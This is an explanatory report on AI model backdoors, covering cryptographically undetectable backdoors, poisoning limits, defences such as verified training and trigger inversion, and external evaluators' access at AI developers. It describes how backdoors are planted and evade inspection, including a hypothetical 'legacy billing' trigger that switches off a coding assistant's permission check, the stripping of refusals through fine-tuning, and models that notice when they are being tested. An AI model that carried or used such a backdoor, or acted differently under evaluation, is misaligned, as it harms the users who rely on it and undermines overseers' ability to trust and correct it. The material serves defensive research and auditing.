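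The best reason for caution about publishing weights may be that publication can't be undone. Any later fix reaches only those users who choose to install it. A developer who waits can still publish next year if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

### Does hiding the weights work?

A common reply is that secrecy won't last, because somebody will steal the weights. This is a sensible assumption for anyone designing a defence. Rivals have also copied some of what closed models offer through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say six China-based AI firms ran large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation doesn't reveal the original weights, but the new model could be a good surrogate if it resembles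 the original closely enough.

Keeping a model's internals secret can be worthwhile even if they might leak. A thief who steals a model may keep it or share it with only a few others, while a developer who publishes it makes it available to every attacker at once. Shannon's advice to assume that the enemy knows the system is about how to design it, and doesn't imply that developers should publish their models.

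Attacks can transfer from one model to another, so the benefit of hiding weights depends on what the attacker can use as a surrogate. Others argue that hiding them achieves little for this reason. The invented payments company gains fairly little by hiding its coding assistant, because outsiders can practise on the public base model. A developer that trained a model from scratch on private data has more to protect. In the ImageNet game, the surrogate attack raised the error rate on defended models from about 28% to 36%. That increase is a serious problem for a safety-critical system, but the models still labelled most of the altered images correctly.

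*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models can lose their safeguards too. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models online, and researchers have used these services to remove the models' refusals. On this view, restricting downloads blocks one way of removing safeguards but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* agrees that closed models have this weakness but says that exploiting it is far cheaper, and the result irreversible, when the weights are public. A company running a fine-tuning service can also monitor its use and close customers' accounts. The objection gives closed developers a good reason to be careful with fine-tuning, but it's a weak argument for giving everyone the weights.

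A much stronger reply is that hiding a model's internals also hides them from defenders. Access helps testers for the same reasons it helps attackers. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access lets an auditor carry out stronger attacks, so an auditor limited to queries may approve a model that a thief with the weights could easily break.

Keeping a model's weights secret protects a supplier who planted a backdoor, because customers who can only send queries can't run a detector that examines the weights. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build such a detector. It flagged 91.4% of the tampered models in a test, with a false positive rate of 9.7%, and didn't need a clean original for comparison.

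The case for hiding internals is therefore much stronger as a defense against outsiders than as a defense against suppliers. An owner worried about both can keep the weights from the public and show them to a few trusted inspectors. A company that downloads an open-weight model can inspect the weights before installing them, but it can't hide them from attackers.

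## The case that some backdoors stay hidden from any inspector

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a supplier can plant a backdoor that nobody could detect without a secret the supplier keeps, even with access to every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to define such backdoors precisely and prove that they can exist.

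### The bank and its loan classifier

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or rejects the loan. The bank tests it on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has a secret key that lets it find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve the loan. Snoogle then sells these changes to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

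The "legacy billing" backdoor had one trigger, which anyone who learned it could use. Snoogle's backdoor has a different trigger for each application, and Snoogle needs the key to work it out. The altered applications resemble adversarial examples, but the changes can be much smaller. For an input of *d* numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues put the size of a natural adversarial change at about √*d* and the size of the backdoor's change at about *d*^ε, where ε is small. If *d* is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, the sizes are about 100 and 2.5.

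### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an inspector runs some procedure on a model and then either flags it or passes it. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient procedure, this difference is negligible:

|Pr[procedure flags a backdoored model] − Pr[procedure flags an honest model]|

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, where *n* measures the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or 1 over any other fixed power of *n* as *n* grows. Cryptographers use the term "computational indistinguishability" when no efficient test can find more than a negligible difference.

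The second probability is the scanner's false positive rate. If a scanner flags 90% of these backdoored models, it must also flag almost 90% of clean ones. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it lowers both rates together.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can only query the model cannot feasibly tell the backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if this is still true when the inspector can also read the model's weights and architecture. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proves one result about each kind, and the two results apply to very different models.

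### Any classifier, if inspectors can only send queries

A malicious trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, however it was trained. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

The backdoor relies on digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. If a backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, the model needs to contain only the public key.

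A tester looking for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" could narrow the search by guessing that it contained English words. A signature can't be found this way, and an almost correct one fails just as a random one does, so a failed test gives no hint about what to try next. At the common 128-bit level of security, forging a signature takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) operations, which would take a machine doing a trillion operations per second around 10¹⁹ years.

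Snoogle's scheme, unlike the contractor's, follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the bank can know the whole method and still lack the key. The bank could even collect examples of cleaned profiles without learning how to make another.

Access to the weights would still help the bank, because it might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. The bank couldn't use the weights to find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, but if it finds a component it can't explain, it can reject the classifier without seeing the backdoor work.

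### Inspectors who see everything, but only for simple networks

The white-box result is much stronger, but it covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In both, the training procedure fills the hidden layer with random numbers, but they differ in the function each unit applies to its input.

Snoogle can use exactly the data and training algorithm the bank specified and tamper only with the random numbers. Under the paper's assumptions, even if the bank receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient procedure can distinguish the model from one trained without tampering. An accurate log of the data and code wouldn't reveal the tampering either, because Snoogle changed neither.

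Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose somebody invented a training method that guaranteed a model with no adversarial examples. If a malicious trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor under that method, it could deliver a model in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test would distinguish that model from an honestly trained one.

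The white-box backdoors have a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out how to alter others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious problem with the Fourier version. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor provides, so the planter can hide the tampering but gains no special power from it.

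### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

Nobody has proved that the problems behind these results are hard, and in 2026 AI systems overturned some long-held beliefs about which problems are.

The proof of the Fourier result assumes that even a quantum computer can't efficiently solve certain problems about the shortest distances in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic shared results from an internal AI model that included a new quantum attack on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. A group of cryptographers reports in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its results strengthen the case for relying on them. In *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin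 (2026) counts three of Anthropic's four papers as support for lattice-based encryption. The Fourier backdoor needs only unstructured lattices, so its assumption still stands.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't break undetectability either. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Undetectability requires only that no polynomial-time method can detect the backdoor, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. A method that takes 2^√*n* steps is faster than exponential, but for *n* = 10,000 it still needs about 10³⁰ steps, while a method that takes *n*³ steps needs 10¹². CIRG mentions attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation, but describes them as only slightly faster than exponential. The refutation didn't provide a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, which would have broken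 all the assumptions at once.

The ReLU result depends on a different problem, called sparse PCA, which asks whether a mass of random-looking measurements contains a faint pattern involving only a few of them. Its difficulty rests on that of the planted clique problem, which asks whether somebody has hidden a group of people who all know each other in a random network of acquaintances. In a network of 10,000 people, researchers believe that no efficient method can reliably tell whether the group is there if it has far fewer than 100 members, the square root of 10,000. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this belief as widespread, but it did so in May 2026, before the autumn's AI results. The lattice findings don't bear on the belief directly. The safety margin was always smaller for planted clique, because a known method solves it in roughly *n*^(log *n*) steps, which is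 slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. A black-box backdoor built on an affected signature scheme might become detectable. But whoever plants the backdoor could switch to another signature scheme, because these can be built from any one-way function.

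All these guarantees describe what happens as *n* grows, so they don't establish how hard it would be to inspect a network of a particular size. The new lattice attack shows how much the difficulty at a particular size can differ from what an asymptotic result suggests. The attack is a major theoretical advance, but CIRG estimates that using it on even the smallest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

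### Theorems about deeper networks

Later researchers have extended the white-box result to models that look more like those in use. Bogdanov and colleagues cover a class of deep networks and hide the backdoor even from inspectors with unlimited computing power. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, and it compresses *n* inputs into a smaller number, *m*.
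- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so that a small change going in can't become a huge change coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Under these conditions, any inspector flags backdoored and honest models at rates that differ by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the rates differ by at most about 0.1. An inspector given a model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored would then be right at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

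All networks of this kind contain pairs of very different inputs that produce almost identical outputs. Finding such a pair is infeasible with ordinary computing power, but whoever planted the backdoor can use a secret to produce one for any input. An inspector with unlimited computing power could also find a pair, but that wouldn't show that anybody had tampered with the model, because honest networks contain them too.

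Such a backdoor is less useful than Snoogle's because its owner can make two different inputs look alike to the model but can't make it produce any output they choose. A developer could also use the trick honestly, by revealing the secret to prove that they trained the model.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers more familiar models, namely trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. On CIFAR-10 its backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than chance across all the tests. But its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. A customer who has the original file can see that somebody changed the weights, and can refuse the new file without knowing whether the change is noise or a backdoor. The tampering also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about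 8 percentage points, which a customer who knew the original's score might notice.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe one result, by Kalavasis and others, that does apply to language models. It relies on obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The method is far from practical. It also requires even models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs, and a careful customer could refuse to buy any model that contains them.

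### Who could plant one

The people who carry out these attacks control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only poison the data is in a much weaker position, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues:

1. The poisoner has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the model encounters it only through labelled examples.
2. For the backdoor to work on new triggers, training must learn the rule from those examples.
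3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.
4. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, poisoning can't install it in the first place.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. Attacker and defender each trained a model on the same number of examples. The table gives their accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

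| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples for the hard rule but couldn't apply the rule to new lists. The two rules were equally secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect the easy one.

This is a good argument against a cryptographic backdoor planted through ordinary poisoning, but it is of limited use to a defender, because a company with thousands of labelled triggers already knows that its model has a backdoor. Reconstructing the rule would help the company block further attacks after an incident, but wouldn't help it decide whether to trust a model that has never misbehaved. Kaneko acknowledges that getting representative examples is the hard part. The proof also doesn't cover poisoners who use the secret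 key to design the inputs themselves, though Kaneko knows of no attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy that way.

For the payments company, the dividing line is roughly this:

| Who | What they control | Could they use a cryptographic backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants text on public websites | Some training data | Probably not |
| Insider who only prepares data | Training data | Probably not |
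| Contractor, or a firm that repackages models | The delivered weights | Yes, in principle |
| Insider who runs the training | Data, random numbers and weights | Yes, in principle |
| Careless developer | Whatever the job covers | No, because nobody is hiding anything |

Khilar makes a similar distinction, and presents the recovery of trigger words from poisoned fine-tunes as an example of Kaneko's argument. But the contractor delivers the weights, so they aren't limited to poisoning. Kaneko cites a 2024 paper in which Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor by writing cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They claim that inspectors can't trigger the backdoor's behavior, though inspectors might still notice that something is there.

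No practical white-box theorem yet covers a coding assistant, so the company can't conclude that inspection is hopeless. But a contractor's backdoor only has to evade the tools the company actually uses, so the lack of a theorem offers little reassurance.

### Defences that don't have to find the backdoor

The bank could require Snoogle to prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly, using cryptographic methods for checking outsourced computation. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the numbers, Snoogle could prove it drew them fairly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

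Such proofs take much more work than the training itself. They also suit a bank that knows exactly how to train its model and only wants to rent computers. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise, there may be no agreed procedure to check. Proof of correct training also doesn't protect against poisoned data, because a correctly run algorithm will still learn whatever the data contains.

The bank might instead train the finished model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail completely, because anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but that gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes. The conversion might also expose whoever planted the backdoor, since a customer would notice that fine-tuning had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box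 backdoors can survive further training.

Another remedy is to run the classifier on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. If Snoogle's change is much smaller than the noise, it has little effect on the average. But if Snoogle knows how much noise to expect, it can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and the bank can't keep increasing the noise without making the classifier less accurate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) rejects this kind of smoothing as a defence against malicious backdoors. An attacker who cares about one particular input can corrupt the answers to all the inputs near it, so that their average is also wrong.

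Their own proposal is to question the model at random points far from the suspect input. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45 safely, pick a random number, say 80, and ask three questions:

- 37 + 80 gives 17.
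- 45 − 80 gives 65.
- 17 + 65 gives 82, the correct answer.

An attacker who corrupted the program's answer to 37 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. After 101 rounds with fresh random numbers, the most common answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time.

This defence needs no access to the weights, so it works equally well on a closed model. However, the 2024 proofs cover only tasks whose true answers nearly follow a simple pattern, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Some credit scoring might come close to that, but nobody has shown how to split a request for payment software into random requests whose answers combine into the right code.

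A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and try to catch the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender has the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker may change the model's answers on at most a fraction ε of inputs. If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of failure is on the order of one in a thousand. For a network with billions of weights, the formula gives a useful guarantee only if the trigger is extremely rare.

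With realistic computing power, defenders can protect any type of model that can be learned efficiently. They can protect decision trees with especially little computation when all inputs are equally likely. But under standard assumptions about obfuscation, no efficient defence works for computer programs in general. A real contractor would choose the trigger, but Christiano and colleagues have to assume that it is chosen at random, because otherwise an attacker could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

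## The case for showing internals only to chosen inspectors

A middle position between publishing a model's internals and hiding them is that qualified inspectors should see them under agreed conditions and the public should not. Defenders gain from understanding a model and attackers gain from having access to it, and a developer can provide that understanding without giving attackers access. For example, a detector needs the weights to look for a backdoor, but its result doesn't contain any of them. The payments company's contractor could let an inspector scan the coding assistant on the contractor's premises and give the company only the result.

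In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a similar reason for inviting inspectors. It says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

Understanding a model can't be completely separated from having access to it, since a published account of the assistant's permission check would also help anyone who wanted to remove it. An inspector who finds a weakness may have to keep it private until the developer has fixed it, which software researchers call coordinated disclosure.

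### Explaining a decision without giving away the model

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) shows exactly how to give people true explanations from one simple kind of model while revealing little else. In the paper, a lender must explain each refusal but doesn't want rivals to copy its model. The model is a set of rules, each made up of conditions, and it refuses anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule.

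Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with an income below 5,000. If the lender quotes that rule to a 19-year-old applicant, a rival learns how the model treats everyone below that income. The method, called Faithful Defense, adds conditions that are also true of the applicant, so the explanation might be "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". This is still true, because the model rejects everyone who meets both conditions, but the rival doesn't learn that the model also rejects older people with the same income.

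The explanation is faithful if *R* ⊆ *E*, where *R* is the set of conditions in the rule and *E* is the set in the explanation. Anyone who meets all of *E* then also meets all of *R*, so the model refuses them too. The method looks for a limited number of extra conditions that leave as few people as possible in the lender's data matching *E*. An exact search usually takes seconds. A faster version picks one condition at a time, always the one that rules out the most remaining people. It always rules out at least 63% as many people as the best choice of the same number of conditions would.

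Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, with attackers who could send 2,000 invented applications and train a copy of the model on the replies. On two datasets, the copies usually made more mistakes with this method than when the lender quoted its real rules or added conditions at random. The advantage was less clear on the third. In some tests, the method's explanations helped the attacker hardly more than no explanation.

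The researchers also tested LIME, a popular tool that explains a decision by approximating the model. LIME's explanations matched between 3.3% and 19.8% of the applicants whom the model would have approved, depending on the dataset, while those from Faithful Defense matched none. But an attacker can build true explanations directly into a copy of the model, and after about 1,000 queries LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better. Faithful Defense only slows attackers down, because they can still copy the model with enough queries.

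The guarantee does little to expose tampering. The lender explains only refusals, so a backdoor like Snoogle's, which gets loans approved, would never lead to an explanation. An inspector who could read all the rules might notice a suspicious exception, which is a good reason to show inspectors more than applicants see. The method also requires a model made of rules, and nobody can write a coding assistant as a set of rules.

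### From testing finished models to working inside the company

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They also suggested that technical, physical and legal safeguards could limit the danger of leaks.

Outside testers nevertheless often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A developer may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, the danger depends on the developer's monitoring as well as the model, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

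Outside evaluators' access to AI models widened quickly in 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies shared their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the sort of access employees have.

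Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to six METR staff, along with company equipment and desks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI reached in November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

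| Inspector | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team | Its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
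| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | Its findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Results for released models only, with possible redactions |
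| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Lessons and findings as the work goes on, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Of OpenAI's four inspectors, Goodfire has the clearest assignment to study weights and activations. An inspector may be allowed to run a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training, without being allowed to read the weights themselves. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for METR, which refer to "sampling" checkpoints, and sampling requires access only to their outputs. At Anthropic, the six METR staff's access to the weights presumably depends on how much access the company's own risk assessors have.

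Much of the new access is therefore outside-the-box access to records, test results and staff. It can help expose tampering, especially when it includes the training data. But these inspectors are mainly looking for models that have learned to misbehave through ordinary training. They might come across a planted backdoor, but searching for one would be a separate task.

The agreements also restrict how inspectors can use what they learn. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will give a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's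 board its full, unredacted findings, including any about internal models that it can't discuss in public.

### What inspectors learned from private evidence

METR had already shown in October how private evidence can change an outsider's view. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and did not yet have employee-like access. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing.

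Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

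This is good evidence for the middle position. People who had read only the public report had too favourable a picture, and the reviewers could correct it without publishing the examples. But readers still can't see the examples, so they have to take METR's word for how much weaker the monitoring is.

An outside reader can also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged that the report hadn't established it.

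Later work shows how much an inspector may have to leave out. To study how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research, METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

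METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that an inspector with access can still disagree with the company. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Whether a few inspectors are enough

People who favour openness object that a handful of inspectors will miss things that thousands of outsiders might find. One reply is that few people who download an open-weight model ever study its weights, and those who do seldom have its training data. A small team with the records and the time to read them may well find more. Developers could also bring in several teams, as OpenAI has done, although it gave each team a different job.

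The objection is harder to answer when experts disagree about what the evidence means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. On this view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. The public can't find out whether a second team would have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

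Private inspection works better for backdoors, at least when the inspector finds one. If an inspector tells the payments company that "legacy billing" turns off a permission check, the company can check by typing the phrase. A report that the model is clean is harder to check, so the company has to trust both the inspector and the tools.

### Who sets the terms

The company under inspection usually decides who comes in and what they see. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would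 probably have to step aside.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't remove its supervisor. Anthropic does say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its eleven-week assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI.

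OpenAI keeps tighter control, approving the Transluce staff who take part and deciding whether they get any further access they ask for. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of inspectors but considers the terms a retreat from what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Goodfire's role looks to him a lot like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

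Apollo has complained too. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already warned that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

The inspectors' main answer is that they can tell the public about such limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. The right makes a misleading endorsement less likely, but it can't supply the missing evidence. If a contractor kept an inspector away from the one dataset that mattered, the inspector could report only that it hadn't seen the data.

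That would still be enough for the payments company, which could refuse to pay until the contractor produced the dataset. Customers can write inspection into a contract, but the general public has no contract with a leading developer, so inspectors acting for the public will probably need legal powers to insist on seeing something.

### Another route for theft

People who favour secrecy worry that each new inspector is another person a spy could bribe, blackmail or hack. Suppose 200 employees can already reach a model's weights, and everyone with access poses the same risk. Adding six inspectors would then increase the risk by 3%. The true figure could be higher, because an organisation that works inside several developers, as METR does, is an attractive target.

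Developers can reduce this danger by controlling how inspectors work. OpenAI will screen Transluce's staff for security problems before they start, and they will work on OpenAI's premises using devices it provides. Inspectors don't need to take a copy of the weights home. They also don't need permission to change the weights, so a developer can let them read a model without letting them tamper with it.

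Letting in chosen inspectors still carries some risk, which a developer could avoid by keeping them out. But then only the developer's own staff could look for a backdoor, and one of them might have planted it.

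## Whether scanners can find an unknown backdoor in a finished model

The payments company has the contractor's file of weights and no reason to suspect the words "legacy billing". In this situation it could use a scanner, a program that judges whether somebody has planted a backdoor in a finished model. Scanners now catch most of the simple backdoors that researchers plant in small and medium-sized language models. There is much less evidence that they catch subtler backdoors, and nobody has measured how well they work against real attacks.

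### The TrojAI programme

In 2020 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to develop scanners for backdoors, which it calls "trojans". The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organisations buy or download their models and seldom see the training data. TrojAI therefore asked its research teams to look for trojans using only the finished model.

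The testers, led by NIST, trained 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them. For each round they published some labelled models for the teams to practise on and kept others secret. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the secret models with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST didn't send out the test models because TrojAI wanted automatic tools, and a researcher who had the models might have solved the problem by hand.

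The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added object detection, language tasks, simulated robots and game-playing agents, malware detectors, and finally large language models with up to 9 billion weights. The rounds varied enormously in size:

| Round | Practice models | Secret test models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100, plus 100 held in reserve |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504, plus 504 held in reserve |
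| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 120 | 120, plus 120 held in reserve |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |

The leaderboard ranked detectors by measures such as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With only 12 test models, AUC is a coarse measure. If six have trojans and six don't, there are 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and ranking one more pair correctly adds almost 0.03 to the AUC.

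While preparing the Android round, the testers tried existing detectors to make sure the task would be hard. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against the most difficult poisoning method. The models being scanned were simple networks, far smaller than a language model. A buyer also can't tell from an AUC of 0.87 how many clean models the detector would flag, because that depends on the threshold the buyer sets.

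### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

TrojAI's teams mostly used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and never runs the model. A typical version works like this:

1. Collect many models of the same design and label them as clean or trojaned.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a few summary numbers, such as the average size and spread of the weights in each layer.
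3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from those numbers.
4. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and see which group it resembles.

This is fast and takes little compute. It worked best on small models, and only when the team had a good set of labelled examples, which a company checking one contractor's file is unlikely to have. On large models, the trojan's effect on the weights was too faint to stand out. Suppose a trojan noticeably changes 10,000 weights. That is one in 100 in a network with a million weights, but one in 900,000 in a network with 9 billion.

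Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier that reads road signs, the basic procedure is:

1. Pick a possible wrong answer, such as "speed limit".
2. Put a small patch on a batch of ordinary images of other signs.
3. Calculate how a change to each pixel of the patch would affect the chance of that answer, adjust the patch accordingly, and repeat, keeping the patch as small as possible.
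4. Do the same for every other answer, then compare the patches. If a tiny patch turns almost everything into a speed limit sign, while the other answers need much larger ones, the tiny patch is probably a trigger.

Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially once models got bigger, though it takes far more computation than weight analysis.

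The testers made the backdoors harder to find. Some triggers worked on only one kind of sign, so a detector had to consider every pairing of a correct answer with a wrong one. With 40 kinds of sign, that means 1,560 searches instead of 40. Other triggers recoloured the whole image, like a photo filter, so a detector looking for a small patch would miss them.

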